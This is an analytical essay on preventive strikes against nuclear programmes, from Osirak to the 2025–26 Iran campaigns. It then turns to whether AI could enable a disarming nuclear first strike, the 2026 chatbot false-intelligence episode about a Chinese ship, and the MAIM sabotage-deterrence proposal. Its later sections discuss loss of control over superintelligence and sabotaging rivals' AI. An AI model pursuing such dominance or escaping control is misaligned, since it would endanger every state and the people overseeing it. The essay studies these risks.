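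### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War destroys things that both sides want to keep, so there should usually be a peaceful deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach it. One of his answers was that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise to stay moderate, because no one can enforce the promise and the state will gain by demanding more once it is strong. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power rather than from a stable imbalance, however large.

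Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory that yields 100 a year for two years. If they fight this year, A has a 70% chance of winning, the winner keeps the territory for both years, and the war costs each side 10. A therefore expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 from fighting now. Next year B will have a new weapon and a 90% chance of winning. B could then expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from war, so it would refuse any deal that left A with more than 20. Even if B gave A all of this year's yield, A would get only 120 over the two years, so A attacks now.

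Both countries would do better if A received 70 in each year. A would have 140, and B would have 60 instead of the 50 it can expect from war. But A knows that B would demand at least 80 next year. If B's chance of winning rose only to 70%, A could still get up to 40 next year, so a large enough concession from B now would keep the peace.

### Attacking on suspicion

In arguments of this kind, power often shifts on its own, as when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro (2014) pointed out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government can decide not to make. If A can see B's decision perfectly, B knows that starting a weapons programme would bring an attack. So B does not start one, and A has no reason to fight. This is probably the best theoretical argument for threatening a preventive attack.

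The argument weakens when B can hide its investment. B may then hope to finish the weapon before anyone notices, and A, expecting this, may attack without conclusive evidence. In its simplest form, A attacks when

*p × L > C*

Here *p* is A's estimate of the probability that B is secretly building the weapon, *L* is what A would lose if B finished it, and *C* is what A would lose in a preventive war. For A to attack, the expected harm from the weapon must exceed the harm from the war. The rule resembles Schelling's, except that *p* measures suspicion of a programme rather than fear of an imminent attack.

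If *L* is 100 and *C* is 30, A attacks once *p* passes 30%. Suppose A has 100 rivals, 50 of which have a secret programme, and its intelligence services detect 40% of real programmes and never raise a false alarm. They find 20 and miss 30. Of the 80 countries with no evidence against them, 30 are building the weapon, so *p* for each is 37.5%. A would attack any of them, even though 50 of the 80 have no programme. If the services detected 60% of programmes, they would miss only 20. *p* for a country with no evidence against it would then be 20 out of 70, or about 29%, and A would not attack. Better detection would also discourage some of the 50 from starting.

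The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this description. Inspectors had found no revived nuclear programme before the war, and there was none. A low *C* makes such mistakes more likely, because a government that expects to lose little by attacking will act on a weaker suspicion.

Some kinds of uncertainty may make attacks less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how much power is about to shift and has them estimate it from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than the older models predict. So although a government may be more inclined to attack when it cannot tell whether a rival has a programme, it may be less inclined when it is unsure how much the programme would matter.

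The formula also assumes that an attack removes the danger. If an attack only delays the weapon, A avoids only part of *L*, and if the attack makes B try harder, A may avoid none of it.

### China, and the decision to wait

By 1962 the Kennedy administration was worried that China would soon become the fifth nuclear power. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists Kennedy's options, which included striking Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland to destroy key plants. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided that they preferred a Chinese nuclear test to an unprovoked American attack, and China tested a bomb on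 16 October.

Fuhrmann attributes the restraint partly to the expected military cost, because a raid might have started a war with a country of some 700 million people. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change less than Kennedy feared, because the United States could still destroy China. In the formula's terms, officials raised their estimate of *C* and lowered their estimate of *L*.

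They also had poor information about the target. American analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but the first Chinese device used enriched uranium, so an attack on the suspected plutonium plants might not have prevented the test. China has never used a nuclear weapon in war, though that does not prove Kennedy's fear was unreasonable in 1963.

### Osirak and the question of acceleration

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs". Inspectors from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been monitoring the reactor for military use under the agency's safeguards.

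Osirak is the main test of whether an attack can speed up the programme it was meant to stop, partly because Iraq's effort before the raid appears to have been weak. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, judged that the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium. According to the Arms Control Association, the CIA concluded in 1983 that Iraq would have had difficulty surrounding the core with a "blanket" of uranium, in which plutonium could form, without the IAEA or the French noticing.

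*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) re-examined the raid using the wealth of information about Iraq's programme that became available after 2003. It found that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". In an earlier article quoted by Media Matters, Braut-Hegghammer dated the new programme to September 1981, three months after the attack. It had its own organisation, staff and budget, and a clear mandate from Hussein. She also found that losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, uranium enrichment, and that the programme was grossly inefficient. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon a decade later.

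Iraq's programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it, according to Reiter, whom RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes. The raid need not explain all of this growth, since Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 and had other reasons to want a powerful weapon. The date of September 1981 is better evidence of cause and effect than the later budget.

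Defenders of the raid answer that Iraq never got a bomb. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence who flew on the mission, wrote that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes "were never fully resumed" after Israel attacked them. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this misleading at best, because it ignores everything Iraq did between 1981 and 1991. But the argument that Israel bought time does not depend on Yadlin's claim. Iraq did not rebuild the reactor, France refused to help it further, and enrichment was more difficult. Iraq still had no weapon when the United States and its allies went to war with it in January 1991 over its invasion of Kuwait.

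Other things also delayed Iraq's nuclear work. Hussein had two senior nuclear scientists arrested in 1979 and 1980, and the Arms Control Association notes that the war with Iran drained the country's resources. Nobody knows whether he would have ordered a serious weapons programme in the 1980s if Israel had left the reactor alone. If so, the raid probably delayed him by closing the plutonium route; otherwise, it prompted the weapons programme it was meant to prevent. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence favours the second possibility, but it covers only what Iraq had done by June 1981, and Hussein could have changed his mind later.

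So there is a strong case that bombing Osirak intensified Iraq's pursuit of a bomb, but a weaker one that it brought Iraq closer to a bomb sooner. The effect on monitoring is easier to establish. Inspectors had been able to watch Osirak, but they did not know about the programme that replaced it. When American aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1991, some escaped damage because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were.

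### Syria and Stuxnet

Israel attacked a second reactor on 6 September 2007, at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. North Korea had helped to build it, and it was not yet operating. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had asked George W. Bush to bomb it, but Bush refused because he expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Few governments condemned the Israeli raid. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and it is not known to have built another reactor. The civil war that broke out in 2011 would have made a new programme hard to sustain anyway.

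Syria depended on one plant and one foreign supplier, which may be why it reacted so differently from Iraq. Iraq's reactor was also a single target, but Iraq had more scientists and much more money. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggested that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that has mastered the whole process of making bomb fuel can rebuild faster and has officials and institutions with a stake in doing so. She expected mixed results for programmes between these stages. She offered this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to settle it.

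The Stuxnet worm showed that a state could damage a programme without bombing it. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010, and most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It infected the controllers of the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium, and varied the speed of the rotors until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

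Iran replaced the centrifuges within months. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), argued that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the attack and that discovering Stuxnet may have helped Iran to fix its weaknesses. Outsiders could make these estimates only because IAEA inspectors were counting centrifuges at Natanz. Stuxnet did not start a war, and Iran did not expel the inspectors. But Iran already had trained engineers and spare parts, and the attack delayed its programme by perhaps a year at most.

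### Iran since June 2025

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing the next day and continued until 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. These dates come from the IAEA's November 2026 report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Israel also killed nuclear scientists. Georgia Tech notes that it is unusual for a state to use both methods at once.

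The best available measure of the effect is how long American intelligence thought Iran would need to build a bomb if it tried. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say* gives the estimates, which come from anonymous sources:

| When American intelligence made the estimate | Time Iran would need to build a bomb |
|---|---|
| Before the attacks of June 2025 | three to six months |
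| After those attacks | nine months to a year |
| May 2026, two months into a second war | nine months to a year |

If we take the middle of each range, the 2025 attacks added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but the delay was short mainly because Iran had already done much of the enrichment work. Its stockpile of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further to about 90%, and inspectors have been unable to establish where it is.

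The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. President Trump said that one aim was to ensure that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. American aircraft mostly struck conventional forces, leaders and military industry, while Israel hit some nuclear facilities, which partly explains why the estimate did not change. Some analysts also thought that few major nuclear targets remained that either country could destroy easily and safely. A truce stopped the heavy fighting in April, and *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) reported a preliminary peace deal by mid-June. But in August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) still described a continuing campaign, and in mid-November Trump suggested that the United States did not need a deal to end the war.

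Inspection of Iran's nuclear programme has suffered more lasting damage than enrichment has. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July 2025. The two sides agreed new procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board adopted another resolution on its programme. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The same month, the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

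The attacks may have left the attackers knowing much less about Iran's programme, as the case of one plant shows. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began before they could. Seventeen months later, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reported that the agency still had not seen the plant and could not confirm exactly where it was. Diplomats suspected that it was in the tunnels under Isfahan. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the attacks reduced what Iran could build quickly but also made its future decisions harder to see, so the next government that considers an attack will have to rely more on suspicion. In September 2026, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported new alarm about another site, Pickaxe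 Mountain, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike.

Iranian officials say that inspection has made the country less safe, and they accuse the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear programme, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand access while it refused to condemn the strikes, and that Iran had built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Eslami has an obvious interest in saying so, and Iran kept some of its facilities secret long before 2025. But he identifies a weakness in the theory, because openness prevents war only if a government believes that staying open and unarmed will protect it from attack, and Israel bombed the Osirak reactor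 while the reactor was under safeguards.

Braut-Hegghammer predicted in 2011 that an attack could push Iran towards a weapon, because Iran could make bomb fuel but its leaders had not agreed to build a bomb. There is some evidence that the mood in Iran has changed. Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) describes growing calls, including from the clerical Assembly of Experts, to reconsider membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iran has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Press TV is a state broadcaster, so its report may be a warning to the West. In its November report, the IAEA did not find that Iran had diverted uranium to a weapon, but said it could not rule this out. There was no public evidence of an Iranian bomb by the end of November 2026, but it is too early to reject the prediction, because the full extent of Iraq's secret programme took a decade to become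 clear after Osirak.

### Counting attacks, and attacks that nobody made

Because individual cases are easy to choose selectively, the American political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities (*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, 2009; revised version published 2010). The attacks that governments considered but rejected are important because a list of actual attacks alone cannot show how those cases differed from the ones in which a government held back.

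Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) then found that countries were more likely to attack a weapons programme, or seriously consider it, if they had previously fought a violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policies differed sharply. The published coefficient for earlier violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues later reran the original code on the original data and got the same result. The estimate is almost three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

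Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. Fuhrmann's case histories complicate this result. By his account, military costs helped to keep the United States from bombing North Korea in 1994, as they had earlier helped to keep it from bombing China. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then cancelled it at the last minute. India never attacked, partly because officials feared condemnation. A factor can decide some important cases without showing up as an average effect, especially in such a small sample.

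In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their findings to Iran. They thought an attack less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. The two countries then exchanged direct strikes twice in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. The researchers' doubts about effectiveness have held up fairly well. They expected bombing to achieve less than it had in Iraq or Syria because Iran had dispersed its facilities, might have secret ones, and had the skilled people to rebuild.

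A companion study of results examined sixteen attacks from 1942 to 2007. Peacetime raids delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. Attacks worked best when the target was still far from a bomb, which is also when the attacker has the weakest evidence of danger and the least legal justification. Only two attacks, Osirak and al-Kibar, took place in peacetime, so there is little evidence about peacetime prevention. Israel also chose both targets partly because a single raid could destroy them.

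The largest gap in the record is the programmes that governments never began because they feared attack. Suppose fear of bombing persuades fifteen governments not to start, while five others go ahead, are attacked and redouble their efforts. A dataset of attacks would contain five failures and no successes, although the threat had deterred fifteen of the twenty governments. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a threat that deterred perfectly would leave no attacks to count. But there may be few real cases of governments deterred in this way, or none. Leaders who decide against a bomb seldom explain why, and most have several reasons. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, but it also wanted relief from sanctions and had already tried to improve its relations with Washington.

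The record also offers little evidence about attacks on nuclear-armed states, the kind of target that matters most in a contest between the United States and China. Nearly every country on the list lacked nuclear weapons when its enemy attacked or considered attacking. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during the 1969 border crisis, five years after China's first test, but did not. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but they came nowhere near it. No state has successfully attacked the nuclear programme of a country that could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

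## 2017 to 2026: whether AI could make a nuclear first strike possible

If AI could deprive a nuclear-armed country of its ability to retaliate, a first strike against it might no longer be suicidal. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this possibility in Foreign Affairs in 2025, then examined it weapon by weapon in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. They see three ways an attacker could remove a rival's second-strike capability: destroy the whole arsenal, cut the links through which leaders order retaliation, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. A real attack would probably combine all three.

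### Accurate missiles and better sensors

The debate began with ordinary computing, when *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a missile silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Two of the 2017 warheads per silo would leave about 1% of silos intact, compared with 4% in the earlier silo example. Greater accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads that cause little fallout, which might make leaders less reluctant to use them.

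The evidence was thinner for submarines and mobile launchers, which depend on concealment, than for silos, which stay in one place. Ludvik (2017) pointed out in *Article Review 88* that secrecy about modern submarines forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War data. Lieber and Press also modelled the tracking of mobile launchers on North Korea's roads, but conceded in a footnote that the results did not apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China. They concluded, more modestly than the word "era" suggests, that the strongest powers could still protect their forces while weaker ones would struggle.

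*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) considered AI's possible effects by 2040, drawing on three workshops that RAND held in 2017. At one workshop, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could enable a state to track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. A second group, which included a specialist in generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one neural network learns to make fakes that another cannot tell from the real thing, and the group expected defenders to fool tracking systems in much the same way. The report is old and set superintelligence aside as something that would either save or destroy humanity, but sceptics still rely on its point about deception.

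### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest target. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound, which the ocean distorts and shipping noise masks. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that modern submarines are so quiet they sometimes collide underwater.

AI would help find submarines mainly by combining weak signals. A sonar recording, a slight magnetic disturbance and a faint wake in a radar image may each be too ambiguous to act on, but software could compare them across thousands of sensors. Pimpale (2026) argues in detail in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that this could work. He imagines one set of satellites looking for wakes with radar and another using lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light. In clear weather, he writes, lidar could find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres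 of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. To disarm the fleet, the attacker would have to find every submarine, keep track of it under cloud and in deep water, and destroy them all within minutes of one another.

The defender can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay fairly close to home, where their navies can protect them and interfere with foreign drones. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least another 20 years.

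According to the Belfer Center summary, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so even tracking every submarine perfectly would not have let the United States disarm it.

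### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 |

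A single surviving submarine matters because it can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure. In the earlier example of secure retaliation, a government lost 95 by striking first and 100 by being struck, so Schelling's threshold for attack was 95%. If one surviving submarine would inflict the full loss of 95, and the attacker would lose nothing in a perfect first strike, then a 35% chance of perfect success reduces the expected loss from striking first to about 62, and a 90% chance reduces it to about 9. Raising the chance of destroying each submarine from 90% to 99% therefore lowers the threshold for attack from 62% to 9%, a bigger drop than the entire improvement from zero to 90% produced.

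The attacker must also destroy the weapons on land. If the same country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has about a 37% chance of destroying them all. Its chance of destroying every launcher and every submarine is then about 33%.

These figures assume that each submarine's fate is independent of the others, but a single breakthrough in detection could expose them all. Suppose a new detection method has a 90% chance of working, in which case the attacker sinks all ten submarines, and a 10% chance of failing, in which case the attacker sinks none. Each submarine still has a 90% chance of being sunk, and on average one still survives, but the chance of sinking all ten rises from 35% to 90%. Failure is also worse for the attacker, because all ten submarines survive to retaliate.

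An attacker could not rehearse the operation against the real fleet, so its leaders would have to take the probabilities largely on trust. If a president thinks there is an 80% chance that the engineers are right to estimate a 99% chance of success against each vessel, and a 20% chance that the true figure is 90%, the chance of complete success falls from about 90% to 79%.

Strategists disagree about how much a partly successful first strike would be worth. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think destroying 90% of a large arsenal is pointless because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. If a government takes the second view, AI could make a first strike more tempting without making it perfect.

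### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which can hide under bridges or in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. An attacker would have to find every truck deep inside enemy territory and track it until a weapon arrived. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software trained on pictures of launchers, some of which China parades in public, could search that material much faster than they can.

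Faster searching would shrink the area in which a mobile launcher might be. A launcher truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour that drops out of sight for ten minutes could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, a circle of about 314 square kilometres. A five-minute gap would reduce the circle to about 79 square kilometres, and the truck's reliance on roads would narrow the area further. The attacker could then bombard the whole area with far fewer warheads.

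The same geometry helps the defender, because a truck that drives 50% faster more than doubles the area it could be in. Lalwani described other countermeasures to 80,000 Hours, drawing on work by the researcher Thomas MacDonald. A country can hang netting over its roads or build decoys. If it has 100 launchers and 400 convincing decoys, the attacker may have to track and strike 500 vehicles. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. In a crisis the defender could also shoot down satellites, though its rival might take that as the start of a war. Pimpale expects the radar satellites that look for submarines to find trucks too, so an attacker that lost them could lose sight of both.

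### Shooting down what survives

A missile defence would reduce the number of weapons that a first strike had to destroy. It would have about half an hour to detect a launch from Russia or China, separate warheads from decoys, and hit objects travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. AI could make it better at telling warheads from decoys and might help engineers to design lighter interceptors. But engineers would have to train the AI on data about the enemy's decoys, which the enemy could falsify by staging misleading missile tests. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

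Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defence. He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to add missiles. If interceptors cost $100,000, the defender would have the advantage.

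That example needs a hundredfold fall in price. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, before allowing for decoys and misses. Even a tenfold fall looks difficult from Pimpale's figures for two American rocket companies, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research and administration. If AI eliminated those costs, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, production and launch costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80%. Pimpale expects larger savings in defence work, however, where security clearances and paperwork raise prices.

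A rival could also go around the shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, which Geist and Lohn linked to Russian fears of American missile defence. A shield on this scale would take years to build, and rivals would see it being built, so they would have time to respond. But a partial shield could still help a country that struck first, which is why the ABM Treaty restricted such defences.

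### Disrupting or deceiving command

American nuclear command, control and communications relies on more than 150 systems, including infrared satellites that detect missile launches and aircraft that serve as command posts. Some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground that could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, and better tracking would not change that. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most likely way for AI to threaten these systems, and the hardest to assess. Hackers might disable warning systems or delay orders while the attacker hunted for the remaining launchers.

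To succeed, attackers would have to get into some of the world's best-protected networks, stay there undetected, and disable many different systems at once. They could practise only on a model built from incomplete intelligence. If the victim discovered them, it might conclude that a first strike had begun.

Defenders can keep command systems off outside networks and run different software on each. They can also prepare to retaliate without fresh orders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the system detected signs that an attack had killed the leadership.

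Deceiving leaders might be easier than silencing them. Geist and Lohn discussed AI that would advise governments during a nuclear crisis. Reliable advice could reduce human error, but many experts at the workshops feared that an enemy would corrupt the AI's training data or feed it false information. Pimpale doubts that hackers could take over a warning system outright. He thinks they might use flaws discovered by AI to slow the system down or make its operators doubt it while submarine-launched missiles were in flight. On low trajectories, these missiles could reach targets 2,000 kilometres away in ten minutes.

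### Would superintelligence be enough?

Some sceptics think a nuclear deterrent would survive even superintelligence, at least at first. Delaney sets out the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. A state with an early superintelligence would have to disable its rival's weapons before the rival noticed and acted. Cyberattacks might not reach isolated command systems. More exotic methods, such as tiny drones that jam missile launch mechanisms with small explosions, would be unlikely to work everywhere. The rival could still have dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

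"Dozens" is a judgement, but arithmetic makes it plausible. If an attack destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads, 30 would remain. A missile defence with a 90% chance of stopping each one would let through three on average and would stop all 30 only about 4% of the time, and few governments would start a war at those odds.

Better intelligence also may not reliably favour the attacker. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist argues that AI may improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine". Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that Geist also thinks some of the tracking problems may be impossible to compute even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far. He put more weight on institutional obstacles, because even if the technology arrived overnight, a government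 would still have to test it, rewrite its plans and persuade a leader to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on it.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. A rival with years to add decoys, warheads and quieter submarines can probably keep its deterrent, but it may not have time if another country's AI turns a lead of months into decades of military progress. Pimpale's argument requires only that one country can build satellites and interceptors much more cheaply than its rival can build countermeasures, not that it has superintelligence. The sceptics' case is stronger for the first months of a superintelligence than for a lead that lasts a decade.

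Advances in software might also give a rival less warning than new hardware would. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or underwater sensors, but it might not notice that a new AI model had begun to extract launcher positions from images the United States already had. If it didn't notice, it would have no reason to change its defences.

### Why belief matters

Governments must decide how to protect their weapons before this dispute is settled. Geist and Lohn argued that a tracking system can be destabilising just by looking capable, and that one that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does. While a rival's system is unfinished, the threatened country can still use its weapons and has reason to fear losing them. Delaney listed the sceptical arguments but still thought it about 70% likely that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone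 developed superintelligence.

Schelling's model, extended to include losses in peacetime, suggests that this fear could make a government readier to strike first. Suppose a government would normally strike only if it thought an attack on it was at least 95% likely. If it expects to lose its deterrent within a few years, and rates that loss at 80 on a scale where being struck first is 100, the threshold falls to 75%. If it rates the loss at 90, the threshold falls to 50%. Even a very frightened government would therefore need good evidence of an attack before starting a nuclear war, as long as its rival could still retaliate. It would have a stronger motive to act early by less suicidal means, such as sabotaging the rival's AI.

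It might also send more of its submarines to sea and scatter its launchers, which would make them harder to destroy but may look like preparation for an attack. Driving the launcher trucks faster would also lead to more accidents. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), an account of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument on the Bulgarian news site Fakti, adds that a state worried about AI attacks on its command systems may want fewer steps between a decision and a launch. Letting junior commanders fire would allow the state to retaliate if it lost its leadership, but more people could then start a war by mistake.

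Another option is launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. If the government thinks the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 100,000, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. If fear of AI tracking raises its estimate to one in 1,000, the same alarm looks about 50% likely to be real, so leaders are much more likely to believe it even though the sensors are no worse.

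In their commentary *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue more broadly that winning the AI race is less attractive than political leaders often assume. If advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, and if it threatens deterrence, states will take serious risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, whoever is ahead. But a government that thinks its rival will race anyway may still prefer to be in front.

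### The Chinese ship

An incident during the war with Iran in the spring of 2026 shows how AI can also create a crisis through a simple mistake. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, describes an American plan to intercept a Chinese ship based on false intelligence from a chatbot, and presents it as something that could have led to human extinction. CNN had broken the story ten days earlier in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

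An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military had prepared to intercept the ship. Two of them said that aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board, according to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*. Officials then examined the evidence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

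These accounts all depend on CNN's sources, so repetition by other outlets does not make the story more certain. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions and that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The headlines about war also overstate what happened. Boarding a Chinese ship could have caused a serious confrontation, but a nuclear exchange would have required several more decisions in Washington and Beijing.

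If CNN's account is right, the error spread even though a human was involved at every stage. The standard format probably made the report look more reliable than it was. One of the sources said AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Officials still had time to check the idea before anyone boarded the ship, but a government that had adopted launch on warning might have ten minutes to do so.

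## March 2025: the proposal to deter superintelligence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the proposal in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They recommended that governments keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, stay competitive in AI, and use Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to deter rivals from seeking AI dominance.

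### The argument

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the dilemma that the argument starts from. A state that builds superintelligence could use it against rivals if it keeps control, and would endanger every state, including itself, if it loses control. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project even without knowing which would happen.

Making superintelligence easier to control would not remove a rival's fear. Suppose the rival sees a 70% chance that the builder will keep control, and a 50% chance that a builder in control would use the system to subjugate others. The rival's risk of disaster is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3, or 65%. If better safety research raises the chance of control to 95%, the builder's risk of disaster falls from 30% to 5%, but the rival's falls only to about 53%.

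The builder could promise restraint, but Fearon thought a rising state could not make such a promise credible. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances. Delaney considers a stronger commitment, in which the United States would build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block the creation of any AI without that safeguard. He doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits.

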